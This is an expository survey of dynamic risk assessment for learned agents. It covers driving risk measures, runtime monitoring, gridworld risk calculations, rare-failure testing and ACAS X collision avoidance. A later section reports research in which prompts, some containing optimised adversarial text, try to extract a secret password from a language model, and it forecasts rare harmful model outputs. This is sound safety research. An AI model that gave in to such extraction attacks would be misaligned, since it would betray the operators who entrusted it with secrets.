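# Dynamic risk assessment for learned autonomous agents in structured and open environments

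## What it means to assess risk while an agent is running

Dynamic risk assessment means estimating, while a system operates, how likely it is to cause harm in its current situation and how bad that harm would be. It comes from safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep the risks of technical systems acceptable, and its difficulty depends heavily on where the system works. A welding robot in a fenced factory cell repeats a few motions among objects that engineers placed there, and a switch on the gate cuts the power when someone enters. Its risk hardly changes from one minute to the next, so an engineer can work out most of it in advance. A car on a city street may pass an empty pavement and, two seconds later, a child running after a ball between parked vans. A speed that was harmless can become dangerous in that time, and nobody can list beforehand everything that might enter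 the road.

The car also differs from the welding robot if it is a learned agent, meaning that it chooses actions by a rule obtained from data or trial and error instead of one written by a programmer. That rule, called the agent's policy, turns what the agent observes into an action.

### The quantity to estimate

Risk combines two things. Eggert and Puphal (2023), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, give the usual definition, the likelihood of a critical event weighted by its probable severity. A scraped bumper and a collision with a cyclist may be equally likely at some moment, yet nobody would call the risks equal. Most measures in common use nevertheless leave severity out, as Eggert and Puphal note before doing the same, so "risk" in the driving literature often means a probability alone. That probability can be written

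P(harm within the next H seconds | observations so far, policy)

The estimated risk depends on both the available observations and the agent's policy. If a parked van blocks a car's own camera but a roadside camera has a clear view of a child behind the van, the two cameras support different probabilities for the same street, and both probabilities may be correct given the images available. A policy that slows down near parked vans also carries less risk there than one that keeps its speed. This dependence on the policy makes estimates hard to check. If the car brakes on a warning and nothing happens, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the warning was right.

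The horizon H must be long enough for a warning to be useful, but a longer horizon makes the prediction less reliable and gives other people time to react. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) handles this with a fixed cut-off and a decaying weight that makes distant collisions count less than near ones. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) includes a constant "escape rate" in its model of merging at intersections, to account for the manoeuvres drivers use to avert an accident.

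Many estimators work through a hazard rate, the expected number of harmful events per unit of time under present conditions. Suppose the rate is λ and stays constant. The chance of getting through a very short interval Δt unharmed is then 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these chances over all the short intervals up to H gives a survival probability of exp(−λH), and the probability of at least one harmful event is what remains:

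P = 1 − exp(−λH)

With a rate λ of 0.02 per second, or one event in fifty seconds of such driving, and a horizon H of five seconds, λH is 0.1 and the probability P is about 0.095. Over a minute, P is about 0.70, whereas multiplying the rate by the time would give 1.2, which cannot be a probability. When the rate varies, the area under its curve replaces λH. For example, three seconds at 0.01 per second followed by two seconds at 0.2 per second give an area of 0.43 and a probability of about 0.35.

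Some planners add up the small probabilities, which would give 0.43 in the last example. The sum is an upper bound, so it can overstate the risk. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, found such bounds too conservative for overtaking in autonomous racing. Their method takes the planned path of one car and a predicted spread of positions for its opponent. At selected moments it computes the probability p that the two rectangular outlines overlap, converts p into a rate p/(1 − p), and applies the exponential formula to the area under that rate. On 446 overtaking scenarios in a Formula One simulation, the average error was 77% lower than that of five existing methods, and the calculation ran a thousand times a second. The result depends on strong simplifications. The ratio p/(1 − p) has no unit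 of time, so treating it as a rate per second is a modelling choice, which Weiss and Behl defend mainly by its performance. They also assume that the spread of the opponent's positions is known, which is easier to justify on a racetrack with a single opponent.

### Why analysis before deployment falls short

Conventional safety analysis happens at design time. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each could arise and how much damage it could do, and add barriers such as fences or speed limits. A common notation, the bow-tie diagram, traces the path from causes through a hazardous event to its consequences. When engineers cannot know a condition in advance, they assume the worst one. This works well for the welding robot because the list of hazards is short and guarding against the worst case requires little more than a fence.

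The idea of doing part of this work during operation is nearly twenty years old. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) raised the possibility of using design-time analysis methods to monitor a system at runtime. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) starts from the observation that aircraft accidents rarely happen under the conditions that engineers anticipated. For example, in August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth flew erratically after the unit that supplies motion data to its autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers; the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby proposed monitoring running software for broken assumptions, departures from the behaviour recorded in tests, and violations of safety properties. He conceded that monitoring the accelerometer assumption directly would not have been feasible, because faulty components cannot always be detected.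 He added that a departure from tested behaviour may only mean that the testers had missed a scenario.

Wardziński (2008), *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles*, compared two strategies for road vehicles. Designers can identify hazardous sequences of events and build barriers against them, or they can build a vehicle that assesses the risk of each possible action and takes the safest. An earlier paper, Wardziński (2008), *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning*, used the term "dynamic risk assessment" for planning a vehicle's movements in two simulated scenarios.

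The case for runtime assessment is stronger for learned agents because they are harder to analyse at design time. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of detecting people in camera images. Engineers train a neural network for this because they cannot write down how to recognise a person. They then lack both a complete specification to check the network against and adequate means of analysing what it has learned. Even when people write formal specifications, these usually cover only some of the important safety aspects, as Cheng (2023) admits.

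One way to prove that a learned policy is safe is to train a second function alongside it, which serves as the proof once someone has verified its defining conditions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that verifying these conditions over every possible state scales badly. They instead check the conditions during operation, using a monitor that needs no access to the policy. This takes less computation, but it cannot give the same assurance as a completed proof before the agent first runs.

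Feth's 2020 Kaiserslautern dissertation, *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, traced the problem to the environment as much as to the software. Engineers want such systems to behave adequately in unforeseen situations and only partly defined surroundings, so they cannot analyse the full range of behaviour during development. At design time, they can then only assume the worst throughout. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, had argued that this would make autonomous systems impossible to develop at reasonable cost. A shuttle bus that always allows for the worst behaviour of every pedestrian will barely move, so a Kaiserslautern project, *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, set out to base the bus's behaviour on the risk of the current situation.

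A system that uses runtime estimates to drive faster will sometimes drive faster than it should, because these estimates can understate risk as well as overstate it, whereas worst-case assumptions err towards caution by design. Proponents acknowledge the problem. According to a talk abstract from SafeTRANS (2020), a German research and industry network, it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

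### From estimate to action

A risk estimate can prevent harm only if it changes what the system does. Dynamic risk management uses the estimate during operation to slow the system down, stop it or have it ask for help. Schneider and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering describe this process as a continuous loop.

The loop begins with monitoring. Sensors, and sometimes outside sources such as roadside equipment, supply information about the surroundings, while internal monitors track the condition of the system's own parts. More generally, a runtime monitor is any component that tracks a running agent and outputs a warning or a risk score.

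The software then assesses the situation by selecting features that bear on risk, projecting them a few seconds ahead under stated assumptions, and rating the outcome. The measures in Feth's dissertation were meant to apply in any situation, so they left out weather, lighting, road layout and traffic rules. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021) presents the successor framework, SINADRA, which adds such knowledge through a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. SINADRA can then treat a pedestrian near a zebra crossing as more likely to step out than one walking beside a wall.

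The system's own capabilities need a separate assessment, because a car is more likely to hit the same pedestrian if its brakes are worn or fog obscures its camera's view. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know which tractor a farmer will attach, so each device carries a certificate, checked by experts in advance, that lists the safety guarantees it can give and the conditions for each. During operation, the tractor and its sensors send their current guarantees to the baler, which sets a maximum speed accordingly. Uncertain perception can be treated as a reduced capability or as an increased risk, but Schneider and colleagues warn that designers must divide the two carefully, or the vehicle may slow down twice for the same fog.

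Planning combines the two assessments. The planner might lengthen the following distance, lower the speed limit, or change nothing because a detected fault does not matter on an empty road. The system then carries out the plan and must repeat the loop with new observations, because an action such as braking changes both the situation and the probability of harm.

Schneider and colleagues call all this a vision and a framework, and they do not rely on it alone for safety, because the risk assessment may itself contain learned parts that nobody can fully verify. A simpler, conventional mechanism, such as an emergency brake, remains as the last layer of defence and ideally rarely has to act.

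### Structured and open environments

In a structured environment, people can list the relevant states, actors and rules of change in advance, and these stay much the same. In an open environment, situations, actors or rules can appear that nobody listed. Real environments fall between these extremes and vary in how complete the list is, how much of the current state the sensors detect, how freely others act, how often the rules change and how quickly a mistake leads to harm. A motorway has few kinds of road user and stable rules, but leaves very little time to correct a mistake. A warehouse with slow robots and people on foot allows more time, but the people move less predictably than motorway traffic.

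An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines it more strictly for learned components, as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. Under the first definition, a manufacturer can declare "dry roads in daylight" and still be wrong about whether the software is safe there. The paper's monitors learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave the safe conditions.

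Distribution shift is a difference between the situations used to build an agent or estimator and those it now meets. It can happen well inside the declared domain. For example, a detector trained before a new kind of electric scooter appeared may misclassify its rider on a dry street at noon. Schneider and colleagues suggest comparing incoming data statistically with the training data and treating a large difference as a sign that the output is unreliable. Distribution shift can affect the risk estimate as well as the agent. A Waterloo dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses failure probabilities from a known test environment as the starting point for monitoring on the road. This saves work and is sensible as long as the road resembles the test environment.

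A fallback state is a condition, such as standing still, that the system enters when risk is too high and that its designers assume is safe. This assumption is nearly always true for the welding robot. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the accident it was trying to avoid, so it has to estimate the harm that stopping could do before it decides to stop.

### How good is a risk estimate?

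Suppose an estimator has made 10,000 predictions with a five-second horizon, and that nothing reacted to them, so they did not affect the outcomes. The counts below are invented.

| Predicted probability of harm | Predictions | Followed by harm | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 900 | 36 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. This estimator is well calibrated in its lowest group but understates the danger by about half in the other two. It is much better at ranking dangerous moments above harmless ones. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half, which is 0.93 here. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration of the lowest group but would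 not change the ranking measure. Good ranking is therefore enough for a planner that only has to pick the safer of two routes, but weighing a possible collision against the disadvantages of stopping requires well-calibrated probabilities.

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a risk estimate triggers an action. At a threshold of 0.30, the alarm misses 45 of the 100 harmful events and gives 45 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 cuts the misses to 9 but raises the false alarms to 909. Total errors are a poor guide to the choice, because an alarm that never sounded would make only 100 errors, compared with 918 at the lower threshold, but would prevent no harm.

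An alarm also has to leave enough warning time, which is the interval between the alarm and the harm it predicts. A car that brakes from 15 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so a correct alarm one second before impact can only make the collision less severe. The traditional measure, time-to-collision, divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed, on the assumption that a collision will follow. Eggert and Puphal compared an extended version of it with two probabilistic measures on recorded driving situations. The one based on hazard rates detected crashes earlier and raised fewer false alarms in near-crashes and harmless encounters, so earlier warnings do not always mean more false alarms.

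An early experiment with a learned risk estimator shows how easily a single accuracy figure can mislead. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They labelled each scene by time headway, the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, and counted anything under 1.5 seconds as critical. The network missed 9,737 of 76,789 critical scenes and raised false alarms on 19,069 of the 29,381 uncritical ones. Its accuracy was 72.87%, but labelling every scene critical would have scored 72.3%. These counts even include the images used for training. One cause of the errors was that the vehicle that determined the label was often outside the camera's view.

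Feth and colleagues judged the estimator far from usable where safety depends on it. They declined to name an acceptable error rate because it depends on what the alarm sets off. If the alarm triggers an emergency brake, false alarms must be very rare, because each one endangers the traffic behind. If it only turns on a dashboard light, misses may matter more, though a driver still watching the road can make up for some of them.

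## Gridworlds and simulators where an agent's risk can be computed

A gridworld is a toy environment in which an agent moves one cell at a time across a board where some cells are goals and others are traps. It is fully structured because the program contains every state and rule. A short calculation therefore gives the exact probability of harm, without any need to estimate it from data.

### Working backwards from the trap

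The calculation needs a list of the states, the agent's policy, and the probability of each possible next state. Let R(s) be the probability that an agent in state s eventually reaches a harmful state. R is 1 in the harmful states and 0 wherever an episode ends safely. Everywhere else it is the average risk of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities:

R(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, policy) × R(s′)

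If the agent can only move forward, one starts at the end of the route and works back. If it can return to earlier states, no state comes last, so one sets R to 0 in all harmless states and applies the formula repeatedly. The first pass gives the probability of harm within one step, the second within two steps, and so on. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this procedure for the highest probability of harm under any policy, and notes that the values rise steadily towards the correct one. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) points out that, for a fixed policy, one can also solve the equations as a linear system.

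Suppose an agent has to pass five cells beside a trap and slips in with probability 0.1 at each. At the fifth cell, its risk is 0.1. At the fourth, it either slips at once or moves on to the fifth cell, so its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating this calculation back to the first cell gives a risk of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

| Cell | Risk from here, slip probability 0.1 | Risk from here, slip probability 0.2 |
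|---|---|---|
| First | 0.410 | 0.672 |
| Second | 0.344 | 0.590 |
| Third | 0.271 | 0.488 |
| Fourth | 0.190 | 0.360 |
| Fifth | 0.100 | 0.200 |

Suppose the floor gets wet and the slip probability rises to 0.2, but nobody notices. The true risk at the first cell is now about 67%, while the reported risk stays at 41%. The estimates still rank the cells correctly, but they are no longer calibrated. The error would show up only in the record of falls, not in a check of the arithmetic, and it would take time to detect. The wet floor produces about seven falls in ten crossings on average, but the dry floor would still produce seven or more about 6% of the time.

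### Learning risk beside reward

An agent can also learn these probabilities by trial and error. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) give an early statement of this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Following Geibel (2001), they define risk as the probability that a policy leads from a given state to an "error state", which ends the episode. They object to the more obvious method of subtracting a large penalty from the agent's reward whenever it enters such a state, because this leaves the probability of an error unknown and gives the user no way to limit it. They also doubt that a chemical plant's yield and the harm from an explosion that could kill people belong in the same sum.

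Their agent therefore keeps two estimates for every state and action, one of future reward and one of risk. It learns the risk from a signal that is 1 if the episode reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average signal is the probability of an error. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it does need many attempts, and some of them end in error states, which is harmless in a simulator.

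To choose actions, the agent multiplies the reward estimate by a weight and subtracts the risk. The weight starts at zero, which gives the policy with the lowest risk. The algorithm then raises the weight step by step until the risk at some starting state exceeds the user's limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a six by six grid with eleven error cells along two edges. One goal was beside the error cells and the other was in the opposite corner. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy that maximised reward alone exceeded the limit at two cells. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit everywhere, but it sent the agent from some cells to the more distant goal, which lowered the average value from 0.46 to 0.442. The algorithm found a policy between these two that met the limit at all 25 cells outside the error region.

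The algorithm had no guarantee of converging in this setting. Discounting, which gives less weight to errors in the distant future, makes learning more stable but can understate the true risk. The experiments used the discounted risk for learning and the undiscounted probability for checking the limit.

The method also assumes that the observed state contains all the information relevant to the risk. In a second task, the agent controlled the outflow of a tank with random inflows, and an error occurred when the level or the concentrations left their permitted ranges. An agent that observes only the time cannot detect that the tank is probably filling up. When the state also includes its past actions, the computed risk at the same moment is higher if those actions kept the outlet closed.

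### Risk maps for moving vehicles

A table of states is no longer practical once positions and speeds vary continuously. For vehicles, the counterpart of the backward calculation is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which starts from the obstacles and computes which positions and speeds can lead to a collision. It becomes very slow as the number of variables grows. *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems* (Allen, Xiao and Rus, 2023) reports that the computation took up to two minutes for a simulated car with four variables and one obstacle.

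One proposal is to train a neural network to predict the average result of many simulated runs. A program places a car among randomly scattered obstacles. It simulates 32 random control inputs for two seconds each, then 32 more from each end point, and averages the collisions back to the starting state. The proposal's definition of risk also allows measures based only on the worst outcomes. The network learns to predict the average from what the car can observe, including twelve distance readings. The simulator must supply every obstacle's exact position during training to determine which simulated paths end in a collision, but the trained network needs only the car's own observations.

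The average describes a car steered at random, so it is better read as a sign of how much room for error remains than as the probability that the actual driver will crash. Allen and colleagues used it in a guardian that takes over from a driver who heads for the goal and ignores obstacles. When the network's output exceeded 0.85, the guardian braked and turned as hard as possible. They compared it with a control barrier function, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step to keep the car out of forbidden regions. This method received the exact obstacle positions. They tested each guardian on 2,048 random layouts with five obstacles.

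| Guardian | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 55.4% | 0.1% |
| Learned risk map | 45.3% | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| Control barrier function | 46.2% | 35.1% | 18.8% |
| Constant braking | 0.6% | 9.0% | 90.4% |

The learned map cut collisions by almost half, but the share of runs that reached the goal barely changed. Most of the runs in which it prevented a collision ended with the car standing still. Some of the remaining collisions were unavoidable because the car started too close to an obstacle to stop. Much of the learned map's advantage over the control barrier function came from faster computation. The simulated car kept moving while each guardian calculated, which took 2.4 milliseconds for the learned map and 53 milliseconds for the barrier function. A faster implementation of the barrier function might therefore narrow the gap.

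On new layouts, the network's average error was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as in training. In a separate test with mazes, the error rose from 0.018 in training to 0.055 on new mazes. The same kind of generator produced both sets, so neither result shows how the network would perform among kinds of obstacles that the generator never makes. Allen and colleagues also note that the network estimates danger but doesn't indicate how to avoid it. They added the rule of braking and turning themselves.

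### Finding failures that almost never happen

Averaging simulated runs is a practical way to estimate the probability of failure as long as failures are common. If n runs each fail with a small probability p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. For a failure probability of one in 100,000, that means about ten million runs, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same figure.

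Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, reduced this number by learning which starting conditions to test. Their failure predictor takes the starting conditions of a run, such as the shape of a racetrack, and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. A finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so Uesato and colleagues used records of the same agent from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. The predictor also receives the agent's stage of training as an input, so it can distinguish the weaker versions from the final one.

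To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of random starting conditions and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. To estimate the overall risk, the tester accepts each random condition with a probability equal to the square root of that prediction. This makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests than under plain random sampling, so the tester has to correct the estimate.

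Suppose one track in a hundred has a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on a tenth of those tracks and never on the others. Its true crash probability is 0.001. If half of the test tracks have a hairpin, 5% of the tests end in a crash. Hairpins are 50 times as common in the tests as in the original set of tracks, so each crash counts as one fiftieth of a crash, and the estimate is again 0.001. Testers can use similar weights to estimate risk in an environment with a different share of hairpins.

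A predictor has to get the relative danger of different conditions right, but it does not have to be calibrated, because one that is twice too high everywhere leads to the same choice of tests. If it wrongly rates hairpins as harmless, they will hardly ever appear in the tests, and the estimate will usually be too low. If one does appear and the car crashes, that single crash receives a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same weakness in estimates of rare outputs from language models.

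Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing. The table gives the number of runs needed to find a first failure, as a median over five agents, and to estimate the risk accurately. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a factor of three of the true risk, and the method had to achieve this 95% of the time.

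| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| First failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Accurate risk estimate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Accurate risk estimate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are smaller for risk estimates because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Random testing of the humanoid would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, which is more than the agent's training took. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

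Checking the estimates was possible only because simulation makes millions of runs practical. The true failure rates were established with five million random runs for driving and twenty million for the humanoid. The method also relies on the simulator to supply the distribution of starting conditions and to let testers set them. The predictor scores a track before the car moves, so it is a tool for testing rather than a runtime monitor.

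The method's main assumption is that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues say the method is insufficient if they do not. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid controller to follow recorded movements, gives a reason for caution. The controller's training adds noise and random variation, so training failures can cluster at moments that cause no trouble in deployment, while the controller gets no extra practice on failures that occur only in deployment. BlinkMimic therefore measures the deployed policy's failures directly.

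### Forecasting failures from near misses

A system that handles billions of requests may fail in ways that no practical set of tests would reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from near misses. For each prompt that asked for dangerous information, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. This probability can be informative even if every answer seen in testing was harmless.

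The forecast extends the trend among the riskiest prompts. If the riskiest prompt in a hundred causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which gives about 0.002 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, on a scale where this pattern is linear.

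The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledged that the forecast is sensitive to which prompts the test set contains.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that this sensitivity matters on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The error comes partly from chance, partly from bends in the trend among the highest scores, and partly from rare, dangerous kinds of prompts that appear in deployment but not in the test set. No forecasting formula can recover information missing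 from the test set, so they changed the model instead.

The training method repeatedly splits a large collection of tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, measures the error, and adjusts the model to reduce that error. However, a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments to a task's score that would lower its risk.

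Schwarzer and Niekum ran one of their two main experiments in an eight-by-eight gridworld, where an agent had ten moves to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test set of 96 layouts therefore usually contained none with many traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. The risk score was regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They could compute it exactly by working backwards from the last move, because the program contains every rule.

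The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training to earn more reward. The new method did better only after a further correction fitted to past forecasts, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. It also reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

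The other experiment was a password game. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, received a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each task was a prompt that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimised to break the model. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly not to leak the password. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The gain depended heavily on the setting. A first run with a larger model improved the forecast by a factor of only 1.44, partly because that model already leaked the password too often for its failures to be rare.

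The gridworld's risk score, regret, covers a whole episode, but the password game's score covers only the first token of the language model's reply. It is the exact probability that this token, a word or part of one, is the password, so it misses any later leak. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for later leaks by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models in a stricter version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those the password appeared only after the first token. The trained models leaked it in none of theirs.

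They also repeated the gridworld training using the average reward from a few sampled episodes per layout instead of exact regret. The forecast still improved by a factor of 6.5 with one episode and 29.7 with sixteen. With one episode, however, the agent's average reward fell from about 0.76 to 0.16.

In both main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum built the rare danger into the tasks and trained on collections large enough to contain it. On the real toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the replies normal and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They also tested a distribution shift in the password game by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. This raised the original model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83, and training reduced it by about the same factor as before.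 But the training had used examples of the same shift, so the experiment did not test the method on an unanticipated shift.

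## Aircraft collision avoidance

The backward calculation used in gridworlds also works in one real environment, the airspace around two aircraft on a collision course. A few numbers describe such an encounter, a third aircraft is rarely involved, and the decisive part lasts less than a minute. Engineers can therefore compute a response to every situation in advance for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), and an onboard computer looks up the right one each second.

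Collision avoidance is the last of several layers of protection. Airspace design comes first, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes. Air traffic controllers then keep aircraft apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours.

Large airliners now use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it works out whether a climb or a descent would give more separation. It then issues a resolution advisory, the mildest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". A lesser warning, the traffic advisory, only tells the pilots to look out for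 another aircraft.

These rules are hard to adjust because changing one can affect both collision risk and alert rates unpredictably. They also produce many needless alerts. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reported that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Their group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed replacing the rules with a table that a computer optimises against statistical models of flight. People still choose the goals and pilots still carry out the advice, but no programmer writes the rule that links a situation to an advisory. The resulting system has versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu), small unmanned aircraft (ACAS sXu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr).

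### From radar records to a table of advisories

Engineers first need a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave near each other, called an encounter model. Katz and colleagues explain that the models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers searched the tracks for encounters, extracted variables such as speed and altitude, and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. One network generates a starting situation, and the other generates its changes from moment to moment. Both preserve links between variables; for example, aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. Some models also link the two flight paths, because a controller who talks to both pilots affects both paths.

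Encounter models supply millions of realistic test cases. The optimisation uses a simpler model in which the intruder (the other aircraft) accelerates at random and the pilot responds to an advisory after a random delay.

The next step is to describe each situation with as few variables as possible, since every extra variable with ten possible values makes the table ten times as large. Advisories to climb or descend need only five: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. This time replaces the whole horizontal geometry, which a climb or descent changes little. Advisories to turn left or right use seven: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the intruder, the speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until vertical separation is lost.

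Designers then assign a very large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 5 for issuing an advisory. If the probability of a near collision is 2% without an advisory and 0.5% with one, the expected penalty is 20 without the advisory and 5 + 5 = 10 with it, so the system should alert. If the probabilities are 0.4% and 0.1%, the expected penalties are 4 and 1 + 5 = 6, so the system should wait. With these penalties, an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than half a percentage point.

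Dynamic programming extends this comparison to every situation by adding a choice of action to the backward calculation. At each step back from the moment of potential collision, it records the lowest expected cost of any advisory as the cost of the state. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the vertical problem may need as many as 10 million states, yet the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

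The results sometimes surprised engineers with long experience of TCAS. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, it can be best to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher, because an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way and then need reversing. In a simplified version of the model, the table also gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because the pilot could not respond in time to change the outcome.

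Sensors never give the exact state during flight, so the tracking software produces a set of possible states with probabilities. The system averages the table's values for each action over these states, weighted by probability, and chooses the action with the best average. It applies some requirements only at this stage, such as a penalty for descending close to the ground. If both aircraft carry a system, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they do not both move the same way.

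The table stores expected costs, not probabilities of harm, so estimating the risk that remains takes a separate round of simulation.

### The risk ratio

Actual collisions are too rare to count, so testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be a collision. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

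risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions when no aircraft has the system. When testers replay the same encounters with the system on, it prevents all but 90 of the 2,000, but its advisories turn 10 harmless encounters into near collisions. The risk ratio is 100/2,000, or 0.05, so the system removes 95% of the risk. The ratio alone doesn't show that the system caused a tenth of the remaining near collisions.

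Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.0480 for an early ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, in a chart that does not name the encounter set. The ACAS X ratio is 46% lower, but the article's text gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The 54% may be a slip, since it is the share of the TCAS risk that remains. Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both did and both pilots responded.

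*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reproduces later results for a version of ACAS Xa on three named encounter sets. These results compare that version with TCAS rather than with no system, so they are not risk ratios.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-collision probability, TCAS | Near-collision probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
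| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |

LLCEM is Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model for aircraft in contact with air traffic controllers. SA01 must contain much harder encounters than SAVAL, because the near-collision probability with TCAS is almost a hundred times higher. The measured improvement from the same software is therefore three times as large on one set as on another, so a percentage improvement means little unless the encounter set is also given.

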